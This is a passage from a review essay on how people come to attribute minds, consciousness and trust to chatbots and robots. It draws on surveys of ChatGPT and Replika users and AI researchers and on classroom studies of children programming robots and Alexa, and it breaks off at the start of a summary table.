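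Users may find chatbots harder to test than they expect. A chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time because it selects each token from a range of probable ones, so a single good or bad reply proves little. Asking a question with a known answer lets users check whether the reply is correct, but they learn little about how the chatbot produced it. Some users ask the chatbot to explain its mistake, but the explanation is also generated text, and it may sound like a confession without identifying the cause. Users who accept it are assuming that the chatbot can observe its own workings, so they may attribute more of a mind to it than they did before the test.

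Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic or unfair responses from a chatbot. The participants designed 551 conversations, mostly on topics from their everyday use, and often failed to find the problems they expected. They considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found anything wrong, and even people who had been sceptical at first could change their minds quickly.

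Tolsdorf and colleagues think one likely reason trust rose is that people treated the chatbot's outputs as deliberate and reasoned instead of probabilistic. If so, probing left a folk theory of agency in place, and that theory made the chatbot look better. However, people can trust a calculator completely without attributing a mind to it. A participant who saw the chatbot answer a string of questions competently had a good reason to trust it more, even with no view about whether it reasoned. Because trust rose even among those who found problems, simply using the chatbot for a while might have had the same effect.

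*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined how people perceive false or misleading output from language models. Users became more cautious after encountering deceptive information, but they also came to trust the technology more when they saw advantages in using it. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a person who has relied on a false answer has learned from a mistake that harmed them, while a participant who catches one in a study designed for that purpose has lost nothing and may be pleased to have spotted it.

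People also give up outside such studies. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. Students who often had to revise their prompts or ask for clarification were more likely to stop using it. Rewording a prompt is one of the few ways an ordinary user can test a chatbot, but most people reword to get a usable answer, and they have no reason to continue once they find another way to get it. By contrast, an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week. Ammari and colleagues think students were satisfied when a failed exchange was put right, and they connect this with the social rules that people apply to computers. The students who complained, and so received apologies, may instead have been the ones who needed ChatGPT most.

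### When people can predict a complex algorithm

A good folk theory might eventually become a mental model that gives accurate predictions. Popowski and colleagues name three conditions under which people guessed a feed's rankings well. The concept behind the algorithm must be *available* (the person recognises it) and *compact* (a single idea covers what the algorithm does). The algorithm must also be *aligned* with the person (both apply the concept in much the same way).

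If a feed puts posts about football first, most people know what football is, can describe the ranking with that one idea, and would pick out the same posts as the algorithm. A feed that ranked posts by an obscure term from rhetoric would not be available to most users. One that added up likes, the age of the post and the number of exclamation marks would be easy to program but not compact. A feed that put the funniest posts first would be aligned only with readers who found the same posts funny.

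None of the three conditions concerns the algorithm's inner workings. Popowski and colleagues point out that most people could predict which posts a large language model would classify as political, even though the model has hundreds of billions of parameters and works quite differently from a brain. They argue that the three conditions are necessary and sufficient. Their experiment supports this for feeds, but tested only choices between pairs of political posts.

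The conditions help explain the 2018 interviews. Popular platforms combine likes, shares, comments, viewing time and other signals, so no single idea explains the result, and people end up with a list of factors. A chatbot is even harder to sum up in one idea, because it can write a sonnet, correct a spreadsheet formula and refuse a request within a few minutes. People may still predict a chatbot well on a narrow task, such as sorting posts.

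They would probably do so by asking themselves how they would sort the posts. A person can therefore form an accurate mental model of an AI system by using their own judgement as a stand-in for it, without learning how it works. Such a model gives them no reason to stop describing the system in human terms, and might even encourage such descriptions.

### How common a theory is, and what caused it

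Interviewers usually look for variety. DeVito and colleagues and Viana and colleagues both stopped recruiting when further interviews no longer produced new themes. This is a sensible way to discover what people might believe, but it doesn't reliably show how many people believe it. For example, 17 of 28 young people in one university community had malleable theories, but the proportion in the general population could be very different.

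The chatbot studies also leave out large groups of people. Shi and colleagues accepted only people who had used a language model at least five times in the past month, and many of their participants studied computing or a related subject. In an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, weighted to represent the country, 42% had never used a chatbot. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed the survey data and found that 86% of respondents nonetheless knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. People who have never used a chatbot must have got their theories elsewhere, and interviews with regular users can't show what those theories are.

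Interviews also cannot establish what caused a belief. People who say where a theory came from are reconstructing events that may be years old, and they may remember the boyfriend's remark better than the many small observations that made it plausible. Some may have had no theory until the interviewer asked for one. A person who has never wondered why a post disappeared can still produce a reasonable explanation when handed a set of cards, and will probably sound as though they had always believed it.

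## Surveys: whether use and technical knowledge go with belief in AI minds

Surveys can estimate how many people see a mind in AI and show whether this belief is more common among those who use AI more or know more about it. The best-known figure comes from *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), which found that two-thirds of 300 US respondents attributed at least some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

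### What "some degree" of consciousness meant

Colombatto and Fleming collected their data in July 2023. Respondents read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for phenomenal consciousness, meaning whether there is something it feels like to be ChatGPT. The scale ran from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). A third of respondents chose 1. The two-thirds figure includes everyone who chose 2 to 100, from people who slightly doubted that ChatGPT lacks conscious experiences to people who were certain it has them. The average rating was about 26.

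It is also unclear what a rating of 20 means. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* describes the scale as one of confidence, so 20 would mean "probably not, but I can't rule it out". Colombatto and Fleming write that two-thirds of the sample thought ChatGPT had "varying degrees" of consciousness, so 20 would mean it has a little. Respondents could have meant either, and those who were only unsure had not attributed a mind to ChatGPT.

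Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 US adults in July and August 2024. This time 57% chose a number above 1, but the median was 6. In May 2024, 368 US adults had given similar answers in a survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Their median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience was 5%, and Dreksler and colleagues concluded that the public thinks it unlikely. Much the same answers could therefore be reported as "most people think ChatGPT might be conscious" or as "the public doubts that AI is conscious".

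Most people may rate other machines, not just language models, above the bottom of a consciousness scale. In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which most people attributed at least some consciousness to GPT-3 and to a robot vacuum cleaner.

The 2024 respondents gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, but only 12 for ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. Most of them, then, thought ChatGPT was intelligent without thinking that it felt anything. Their ratings of its consciousness were more closely related to their experience ratings than to their intelligence ratings.

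### Heavy users and companion users

In the 2023 survey, more frequent users of ChatGPT rated it as more conscious. Colombatto said in a University of Waterloo statement that "a conversation alone can lead us to think" that something so unlike us has a mind. That may be true, but the survey couldn't show it, because respondents chose how much to use ChatGPT.

In the 2024 survey, Colombatto and colleagues asked separately about the use of digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and social AI such as Replika and Character AI, which people use for company. Only the use of social AI went with higher ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness. Each step up an eight-step scale of use, from never to more than once a day, went with a rating 4.5 points higher. For chatbots, the difference was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The link in 2023 might therefore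 have come largely from people who used social AI as well as ChatGPT.

For *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), Guingrich and Graziano surveyed two groups in January and February 2023: 82 regular users of Replika, which then ran on an adapted version of GPT-3, and 135 people in the United States and Britain who did not use companion chatbots. On scales from 1 to 7, the users gave Replika higher average ratings for experience (3.60 against 1.96) and consciousness (4.00 against 3.01). The non-users' average rating for agency was slightly higher (3.91 against 3.61), but the difference was not reliable.

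The two groups were judging slightly different things. The users rated a companion they knew, while the non-users read a paragraph about Replika, looked at pictures of the app and imagined having a relationship with it. Guingrich and Graziano recruited their users through a Reddit forum devoted to Replika, which people who had tried the app and lost interest are unlikely to read. So the user figures are for committed users, and the gap between users and non-users would probably have been smaller if the survey had included everyone who had ever installed the app.

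The users also had more reason to want a companion with feelings. When asked how they would feel if Replika developed into a living being, users averaged 5.69 on a scale where 7 was "very good", while non-users averaged 2.78. Several users wrote that they had turned to the app after bereavement, trauma or prolonged loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that some people may see something human in the chatbot because they need to, which is consistent with the theory that people anthropomorphize because they want company. This could explain why the groups differed on experience but not on agency, since a person who wants to be cared for gains little from a companion's ability to plan.

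The app people use is only a rough guide to how they use it. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compares users of ChatGPT and Replika, and describes people using each app as an adviser, teammate or companion. On average, Replika users scored much higher than ChatGPT users on emotional trust in their chatbot (by 1.7 points), but only 0.4 points higher on trust in AI generally. A survey that assumes everyone uses ChatGPT as a tool will miss the people who confide in it.

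### Change over time

If using AI makes people more likely to attribute a mind to it, belief in AI minds should have grown as chatbots spread. The longest series of surveys on this question, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, began before ChatGPT existed. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) present results from it in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* and describe it as the first nationally representative survey on sentient AI. In 2021, 18% of US adults thought that sentient AI already existed, and 42% were not sure that it was possible, according to the Sentience Institute, which runs the survey.

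ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the 2021 and 2023 surveys. *Public opinion on AI safety*, which summarizes both, reports that Americans attributed more mind to AI in 2023 and that their median forecast for the arrival of sentient AI was only five years away. But the share who thought it had already arrived seems to have changed little. Comșa puts it at around 20% in the project's later results. People may have come to think of AI as more capable of thought without concluding that it could feel, which would fit the wide gap between ChatGPT's intelligence and experience ratings in 2024.

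The average rating of ChatGPT's consciousness fell from 25.6 in summer 2023 to 21.5 in summer 2024. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that this was because the two samples differed. The procedure had also changed, with the 2024 participants answering additional questions about the populations of countries, using advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Those who did this task before rating ChatGPT gave it an average of 24.2, and those who rated it first gave 18.7. The group that rated it first was more like the 2023 respondents, and comparing those two groups, which is fairest, gives a larger fall of nearly seven points.

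Part of that fall may be due to more careful screening. Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 people who failed attention checks in the advice task, which the 2023 survey did not include. When most ratings are near the bottom of a scale, removing careless people who put the slider anywhere lowers the average. The fall is therefore poor evidence that Americans changed their minds, but it still counts against the idea that growing use steadily increases belief.

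The way researchers recruit people can also produce false trends. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, ran the 2024 AIMS survey on a nationally representative sample and on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. The two samples' answers differed substantially, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census for age and sex. Prolific was also the source of Colombatto and colleagues' 2024 participants, the members of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, and Guingrich and Graziano's non-users.

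There is little survey evidence from other countries. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* found that 74% of 1,736 people in Poland rated ChatGPT above the minimum on the same 1–100 scale, but without an earlier Polish survey, this result can't show whether views have changed. Even papers from 2025 and 2026 often report answers from 2023 or 2024, when models were much weaker than today's.

Another way to follow public opinion is to ask people what they would compare AI to. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a large study by Cheng and colleagues, collected such metaphors because people often struggle to describe how they see a new technology. Some describe AI as a tool, others as an assistant or companion, and many see it as a threat to their livelihood. If "companion" gradually replaced "tool", this might reveal a change in how people relate to AI before many of them said it was conscious.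 But metaphors are hard to interpret as beliefs about minds. Someone who calls AI a thief may be angry with a company for training it on artists' work, without thinking that the software intended to steal anything.

### Technical knowledge

Weizenbaum expected that people who understood a program would stop seeing a mind in it. AI researchers understand language models far better than most people, so on his view they should be much more sceptical of AI minds. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and to 825 US adults. They defined subjective experience as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

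| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that an AI system has subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median chance that no AI system ever will | 10% | 25% |
| Share who think current AI is probably intelligent | 40% | 59% |
| Share who think current AI probably perceives and is aware of the world | 41% | 25% |
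| Share who think an AI needs subjective experience to match a skilled therapist | 46% | 73% |

The researchers were a little more doubtful that the AI systems of 2024 had subjective experience, but less inclined to rule it out for good. Overall, the two groups' forecasts of when it would arrive did not differ significantly. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, but the invitation did not reveal the survey's topic, so a special interest in it is unlikely to have drawn them in.

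More researchers than members of the public attributed perception and awareness to current AI. Vocabulary may explain the difference, since engineers routinely say that a car's software perceives a pedestrian.

The answers about therapists suggest one way knowledge might matter. Someone who thinks a good therapist must have feelings, and who then gets real comfort from a chatbot, has a reason to conclude that it feels something. An AI researcher who thinks good therapy doesn't require feelings can be just as impressed without drawing that conclusion. The first person might instead decide that the chatbot isn't a good therapist.

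People who have studied the question more closely don't seem to be much more sceptical. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey by Caviola and Saad of 67 specialists in AI, philosophy and forecasting, whose median estimate was a 20% chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030. Technical knowledge doesn't settle the matter. Researchers can learn from it how a language model computes its next token, but as Comșa points out, no theory of consciousness is widely enough accepted for them to determine whether a system that works this way could feel anything.

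Blake Lemoine is the best-known example of someone with technical expertise who came to believe in an AI mind. In 2022 Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. *Personality testing of large language models* reports his claim that LaMDA could perceive and express thoughts and feelings, such as worry, as a human child does. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, he based this on LaMDA's apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google rejected the claim, and Live Science reports that he was suspended after making it.

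Lemoine's evidence was what LaMDA wrote, which anyone who talked to it could have judged. His case shows that people who do technical work can hold the belief, but it made the news because it was unusual, so it doesn't show how common the belief is among engineers. He was not entirely alone. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote that the large neural networks of the time might be "slightly conscious". In the 2024 survey, a minority of researchers gave much higher estimates for current systems than the rest, which raised the average to 12%, compared with a median of 1%.

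Most people have much less technical knowledge, but they still differ in how much they have. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), Longoni explains that they measured actual rather than self-rated knowledge, using multiple-choice quizzes of 25 or 17 questions about what AI is, how it works and the ethical issues it raises. The researchers had expected the opposite result and repeated the study several times before they believed it.

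They also compared countries, using one dataset on AI skills and jobs and another on public interest in AI. Interest was higher where skills were scarcer, even after they adjusted for national income and education. The pattern therefore extends beyond the United States, though a difference between countries may not hold between individuals within them.

Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. They attribute the link between knowledge and openness to AI to these reactions, not to beliefs about how capable or ethical AI is. Longoni and her co-authors report that the link changed for tasks that people did not think required human qualities.

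Seeing AI as magical is different from attributing a mind to it. Both reactions involve being unable to explain how a result came about, but some people may attribute the result to a mind while others simply marvel at it, as someone can be amazed by a card trick without thinking the cards have intentions. The quiz also measured knowledge that people already had. Those who scored well may always have been hard to impress, so the result doesn't show that teaching people about AI would make it seem less magical.

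The Polish survey comes closer to a direct test because its respondents rated ChatGPT's consciousness. Older and more educated people were slightly more sceptical, while people on the political right attributed slightly more consciousness to it. However, years of schooling are a poor measure of what someone knows about language models.

### Why use and belief might go together

Experiments can test directly whether talking to a chatbot makes people see a mind in it, and Colombatto and colleagues cite one in which as few as three answers from ChatGPT raised attribution. That effect would be the simplest explanation for the link between use and attribution. But conversation alone does not seem to explain the pattern in their own survey, where frequent use of ordinary chatbots did not go with higher ratings. Perhaps the kind of conversation matters. A companion app that tells users it missed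 them encourages them to think of feelings more than a chatbot that helps with office work does.

The participants were rating ChatGPT, not their companion apps. If using Replika made them think ChatGPT was conscious, the belief would have transferred from one system to another. But the same result would appear if some people were inclined to see minds in machines generally, and therefore both enjoyed companion apps and rated ChatGPT as more conscious.

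Belief in AI minds could also lead people to use chatbots. Someone who thinks a chatbot might understand them has more reason to confide in it than someone who thinks it only rearranges words. The users who told Guingrich and Graziano that they would be pleased if Replika came to life may have felt that way before they installed it. To find out, researchers would have to question people before their first conversation and see who became a regular user.

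A third factor may also produce both use and belief, making them rise together even if neither affects the other. Loneliness could do this, since it gives people a reason to seek out a companion and to see a mind in it. Limited knowledge of AI could too, if people who know less about AI are more likely to find it magical, and therefore keener to use it and readier to attribute a mind to it.

AI researchers show a similar pattern, which limited knowledge can't easily explain. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, researchers who used generative AI more than once a day gave a median forecast of 2043 for when AI would be as likely as not to have subjective experience. The median was 2050 among those who used it about once a week, and 2088 among the 27 who had tried it once or twice and stopped. Researchers who expect rapid progress probably adopt new tools sooner and expect every milestone sooner.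 The analysis was exploratory, and the survey found no such link among the public.

Careless answers could also create a link. Most people in the 2024 survey had never used social AI, so someone who clicked at random would probably appear to be a fairly heavy user. The same person would probably rate ChatGPT well above the median of 6. A few dozen such people could make companion use and belief appear to go together, while having less effect on the figures for ordinary chatbots, which many people do use often. Excluding people who failed the attention checks should have reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

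Comparing new users with long-standing ones would not show whether use changes belief either. People who think a companion chatbot has no mind are likely to get bored and delete the app, while those who think it has one will stay. After a year, the remaining users would attribute more mind to the chatbot than new users do, even if none of them had changed their view.

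## Studies of children and students who build or program machines

Surveys compare people who already know or use a machine with people who don't. Researchers who teach a class to build a machine can instead question the same learners before and after, or compare what they say about a machine they have programmed with what they say about one they have only watched. Much of this research has taken place in kindergartens and schools, with simple robots or with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Some activities teach children the rules that determine what a robot does, while others encourage them to treat the robot as a pupil with a mind of its own.

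### A robot that guards an island

Levy and Mioduser (2007), in *Does it "want" or "was it programmed to..."?*, worked with six children aged five and six at a school in Israel. Each child spent five weekly sessions of 30 to 45 minutes with an adult and a small Lego robot that had wheels and sensors. The child programmed the robot by dragging pictures into boxes on a computer screen. For example, placing a turn arrow under a picture of a dark light bulb made the robot turn whenever its light sensor detected something dark.

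Two such rules can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. If the robot goes forward on light surfaces and turns left on dark ones, it will travel around the edge of a sheet of white paper on a dark rug. The researchers called this guarding an island.

In most sessions the child first watched the robot do something and described it, then programmed it to do something different. For instance, the robot followed a flashlight out of a cave, and the child then programmed it to act afraid of the flashlight. Later the children programmed it to get away from obstacles and to cross a winding bridge. *Making Sense by Building Sense* (Mioduser and Levy, 2010) reports that the children succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts, though in the harder tasks an adult had to point out what the robot was sensing or doing.

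Levy and Mioduser sorted the children's descriptions of what they had watched. Some were psychological, such as "He's trying to pass between the barriers". Others were technical and mentioned sensors, movements or the program, and some mixed the two. Three of the five children with usable recordings described the flashlight task in purely technical terms, and one in purely psychological terms. When they later watched the robot guard its island, none gave a purely technical description and three gave a purely psychological one. One girl, Naomi, said that the robot kept looking at the white paper and "doesn't want to see the rug". In the last task, the robot crossed a chequerboard and moved differently when it wore a hat. Only one of six children described this in purely psychological terms, although three mixed the two kinds.

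The flashlight task needed one rule and the island task needed two. Levy and Mioduser suggest that children who can't disentangle the rules describe the robot in psychological terms because it is brief. Saying that the robot wants to stay on the black squares sums up several rules. This is close to Dennett's argument that people talk about goals when that is the easiest way to make sense of something. The chequerboard task fits less well, because it needed four rules but drew less purely psychological talk than the island task. Levy and Mioduser think the children had begun to learn the language of programming by then. They may be right, but every child did the tasks in the same order, so practice may not be the only reason for the change.

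The adult's questions had a large effect on how children described the robot. When the adult asked about something the child had left out, such as what the robot did when it reached the rug, 19 of 22 descriptions were purely technical and none was purely psychological. But children are likely to answer a question about an action by describing an action. When asked what happened at the rug, Naomi said that the robot turned, then explained that it turned so that it wouldn't see the rug. She added a technical description but kept her psychological one, as the account of coexisting explanations would predict. The adult had also asked her what the robot knew how to do, which may have encouraged her to keep talking about its mind.

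### Whether the technical view carries over

Mioduser and Levy compared these descriptions with what the same children said about behaviour they had programmed themselves. As the tasks became harder, the children's accounts of their own programs became more technical, while their accounts of behaviour they had only watched became less technical. After programming the robot to cross the bridge, five of the six stated general rules, such as what the robot did whenever it was on white. The children could usually explain only about two of the four rules they had programmed.

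Mioduser and Levy point out that the children always watched a behaviour before they built one, so they had had more practice by the time they described their own programs. They had also just spent a session choosing sensors and arrows, which likely made them talk in those terms for a while afterwards.

In the original studies, children who had programmed the robot in one session often described its new behaviour in psychological terms in the next. Williams, Park and Breazeal (2019), in *A is for Artificial Intelligence*, say that the children went back to psychological descriptions when they talked about robots they had not programmed. But the children used the same robot throughout, so the studies didn't test whether the technical view carried over to an unfamiliar one. It may be even less likely to carry over to a different machine, since it didn't reliably carry over to new behaviour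 in the same machine, but this is a guess.

Later papers also disagree about which way the children's views shifted. *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng, 2021) cites the kindergarten study as showing a shift from a technological perspective to a psychological one. The children did shift that way between the flashlight and island tasks, but they partly shifted back in the later tasks.

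One girl, Mali, did apply what she had learned to a new setting. She had taught the robot to be afraid of the flashlight, and when she later watched it turn back at the rug, she said it was as if the rug were the dark and the page the light. She had noticed that the sensor was again distinguishing light from dark. But in the same comment she said the robot was running away from the rug, so her new knowledge had not replaced her talk of fear and escape.

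### Building compared with watching

*Kindergarten Children's Perceptions of "Anthropomorphic Artifacts" with Adaptive Behavior* (Kuperman and Mioduser, 2012) reports a similar comparison among ten children at an Israeli kindergarten that had a special technology curriculum. The study counted statements instead of classifying whole descriptions. The children used human-like language in 54 of 107 statements (50%) about behaviour they watched, and in 194 of 577 (34%) about behaviour they built. The gap was wider in the hardest task, at 64% against 30%, though the 64% is based on only 22 statements.

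These percentages are easy to misread because the children talked about five times as much while building, and so made more human-like statements in total. A child choosing a rule has to say things like "turn left" and "black", which add to the technical count even if the child's beliefs about the robot's mind stay the same. Human-like wording also wasn't always good evidence of such beliefs. One child announced "I have left the maze" when the robot got out, then explained that this was because the child had directed it. The word "he" is even weaker evidence, since Hebrew has no equivalent of "it".

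In *5-7 Year Old Children's Conceptions of Behaving Artifacts*, Spektor-Precel and Mioduser (2015) made a fairer comparison by randomly assigning 24 children aged between four and seven to two groups. Over nine or ten sessions, one group programmed a Lego robot while the other watched behaviour that the experimenter had programmed out of their sight. All the children answered questions about people and robots before and after the sessions. In one question, a boy called Roey sets a robot to move forward, but it goes backwards when he puts it on the floor. The answer that Roey had operated it wrongly was correct, because it traces the movement to the program and not to the robot's will.

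Both groups came to better understand that a robot can act on its own and respond to its surroundings. Spektor-Precel and Mioduser looked closely at four of the children, two builders and two watchers, and concluded that building helped children explain some of the robot's behaviour. Building may therefore add to what children learn, but they can apparently learn a good deal by watching a machine repeatedly and discussing it with an adult. The study had no group that neither built nor watched, so the children may have improved because they answered similar questions twice.

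### Robots that learn from children

Children have more reason to become attached to a robot with a face and a voice than to a Lego vehicle. In 2006 Sherry Turkle and colleagues described children's encounters with two such robots, Cog and Kismet, in which researchers showed the children how the machines worked. Williams and colleagues conclude from earlier research that children's emotional connection to social robots, and the psychological traits they attribute to them, persist even after they have seen how the robots are built and programmed. On Nass and Moon's account, social behaviour should survive such a demonstration because it never depended on belief. Their account explains the attributions less well, since these suggest that at least some children still believed the robot had a mind after hearing the explanation. But a child who watches an expert demonstrate a robot's workings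 gets less practice with them than one who programs it, so the finding doesn't settle how building a robot would affect what children believe.

In spring 2018 Williams and colleagues studied 80 children aged four to six in five classrooms around Boston, using PopBots, a kit they had designed. The children built a Lego character around a smartphone, which talked to them during three activities of 10 to 15 minutes each. In one, they entered the rules of rock-paper-scissors and played against the robot, which used their earlier moves to predict their next one. In another, they dragged pictures of food into a healthy or an unhealthy box. The robot then predicted where other foods belonged by comparing features such as colour, food group and sugar content, and might explain that bananas were probably healthy because corn was. In the third, they taught the robot how fast a happy or a sad tune should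 be, played it a melody and listened to its version.

Before and after the activities, two cartoon monsters gave the children opposing opinions, for example that robots are like toys or that they are like people. Each child sided with one monster or said they were somewhere in the middle.

The children who understood the activities best did not see the least mind in the robot. In the top quarter on a test of the three activities, 73% said afterwards that robots were more like people than toys. In the bottom quarter, 53% said robots were more like toys, and 58% thought robots were less smart than themselves. Williams and colleagues report that the top scorers tended to see robots as smarter than themselves, though the difference in views about smartness fell just short of statistical significance.

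The test itself could have produced some of this pattern. In one question, children learned that the robot thought a girl called Sally would play paper next, and had to say what it would play to beat her. In another, they had to say where the robot would put corn if someone had taught it that ice cream was healthy and bananas were not. To answer, a child has to accept that the robot has beliefs and that some of them may be false. Williams and colleagues chose this approach because they hoped children would find algorithms easier to understand if they thought about the robot's "mind". Children who readily thought of the robot as having a mind would do well on the test and also be more willing to compare robots to people.

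Age could also explain some of the difference between high and low scorers. After the activities, 80% of pre-kindergarteners (ages four to five) said robots were more like toys, compared with 15% of kindergarteners (ages five to six). The older children also scored slightly higher on the test, so the top quarter probably included more of them. And because Williams and colleagues compared the top and bottom quarters after the activities, the high scorers may have thought of robots as people before they started.

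For the whole group, answers changed significantly on two of the five questions. Many children who had said that robots always follow rules changed their minds, perhaps because the robot had altered their tunes, and many now thought robots were more like adults than children. If anything, these answers suggest that the children credited robots with more agency. But answers about whether robots are like people or toys did not change significantly.

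A lesson like this may have little effect on a child's idea of other robots. After the activities, a six-year-old, Jane, said that PopBots and similar robots were just toys and that the only real ones were in films. When the researcher said that there were robots in her laboratory, Jane replied that those weren't real either. Jane had no reason to apply anything she had learned about PopBots to the robots in films, because she didn't think they were the same sort of thing.

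### Moving agency from the device to the programmer

*How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change when training and coding* (Druga and Ko, 2021) studied 52 children aged 7 to 12 at after-school programmes and community centres in Massachusetts. Over four weeks, the children interacted with Alexa and two small robots, Jibo and Cozmo, and then trained programs to sort messages and pictures into categories. In one project, they typed at least five examples each of funny and serious messages, and a cartoon character or robot looked happy when a new message resembled the funny ones. In another, they gave the computer pictures of their hands making rock, paper and scissors, and added more when it failed to recognise a gesture.

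This let the children investigate the program's mistakes. They used a puppy in sunglasses to try to confuse it, and one child typed "doing funny homework" to see which category it would choose. The children changed the examples, tested the program again and argued about what had gone wrong. This is much closer to a controlled test than the everyday probing of feeds and chatbots, because the children knew exactly which examples the program had learned from.

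Druga and Ko report that children became more sceptical about what smart devices could do as they began to attribute agency to the people who program the devices instead of the devices themselves. One child said of Alexa, "I think they programmed her so she acts nice". Another thought a device was smarter, but added that "a person created it so its as smart as the person". The evidence for this shift comes from what the children said in discussions, some held before they had trained anything, so a few may have held this view from the start. They could also have picked it up from each other, and Druga and Ko note that not every child spoke.

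The ratings give less support for a general change. Druga and Ko compared answers to five questions and set a strict significance threshold of 0.01 because they were running several tests. The only change that met it was that children became more likely to say the device would not remember them. Children also rated the devices as less friendly, but this change missed the threshold (p = 0.017). Their answers about whether a device was smart, understood them or cared about them did not change significantly.

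Even the answer about memory is ambiguous. An eight-year-old explained that a robot doesn't have to remember things because people have already programmed them into it. The child was mostly describing a machine that doesn't need memory in the human sense, rather than a weaker mind. The final figures also leave out a bilingual public school, attended mostly by children of immigrants, where snow cancelled the last session.

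### Programming Alexa

Older students had a different reaction to Alexa. Van Brummelen and colleagues taught 47 students aged 11 to 18, recruited through American schools with many low-income families, in five online sessions of two and a half hours each. The students talked freely to Alexa on the first day, then built three programs from visual blocks. The first let Alexa answer greetings, the second was a calculator that could multiply two numbers on request, and the third read out text from a phone. The students also had lessons on machine learning and ethics, and on the last day they presented their own projects, including a "Meme Maker".

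Students in a study by Van Brummelen and colleagues rated Alexa as more intelligent after learning to program it, with the average rising from 5.6 to 6.0 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had expected the students to find it less intelligent and less human-like. The students also felt closer to Alexa, and their average rating for closeness rose from 3.0 to 3.5. Both changes were statistically significant (p = 0.003 for each) and would remain so after a correction for all eight ratings. Ratings of how alive, human-like, friendly, safe or trustworthy Alexa was did not change significantly, nor did ratings of whether it was smarter than the student.

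The students did change how they described AI, using more words such as "program" and "learn" and fewer comparisons with humans. The ratings of Alexa don't support the conclusion that the students saw less of a mind in AI, though their descriptions alone might have suggested it.

Van Brummelen and colleagues suggest that the students may have respected Alexa more because they discovered how complicated it was. They also suggest that the students may have felt closer to Alexa because it had seemed independent at first and later seemed to depend on their own work. Neither explanation requires Alexa to have feelings, since a person can feel close to a guitar they have built. A week with Alexa might also have produced the same result without any programming. The study had no group that simply used Alexa for five days, so nobody can separate the effect of building from that of spending time with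 it. The same problem affects Tolsdorf and colleagues' finding that trust rose after people probed a chatbot.

The study could have missed part of the change because students gave their first ratings on the second day, after they had used Alexa and learned to program with blocks. Forty-five students completed this questionnaire and 38 completed the final one. However, it is hard to explain the rise in intelligence ratings as students repeating their teachers' views to please them, since the teachers had expected the opposite.

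### Parents and children together

Most of these learners were too young for their results to show much about how adults would respond. *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues, 2023) included children aged 11 to 17 and their parents, from countries including India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan and the United States. In two three-hour online classes, they programmed Alexa to answer questions about carbon footprints, discussed how technology affects society and came up with ideas for their own conversational agents. Forty-nine people answered at least one of the three questionnaires, and 35, including 14 parents, completed the last.

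After the classes, participants saw conversational agents as more like friends and less like co-workers (the average moved from 3.58 to 3.24, where lower means closer to "friend"). This fits the closeness that students felt in the earlier workshop. But the result was only modestly significant, and the researchers made many comparisons, so chance is a more serious possibility.

The children rated Alexa as more human-like than the parents did, and neither group's ratings changed much after the programming activity. The children's average went from 2.74 to 2.79, and the parents' from 2.11 to 2.13. Yet in their written answers, 62% of participants said their view of conversational agents had changed. They may have been thinking of other qualities, such as how competent an agent is, or may have assumed that a class ought to have changed their minds.

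Programming experience from before the classes wasn't consistently linked to one view of Alexa either. In the study with parents, people who had used a text-based programming language began with a lower opinion of Alexa's competence than people who had never programmed. In the five-day workshop, students with more programming experience tended to find Alexa more human-like. These results can both be true, because a person can think a machine is incompetent and still find it human-like. But neither clearly supports the idea that people who know how to program see machines as less human-like.

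Adults who build AI systems for a living have had far more practice than anyone in these workshops. In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers were a little more doubtful than the public that any AI system already had subjective experience. But the survey took place only once, after the researchers had entered the field, and people who doubt that machines can feel may be more likely to choose the work.

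### What differs between ages, outcomes and systems

| Activity | Learners | What changed | What showed no clear change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
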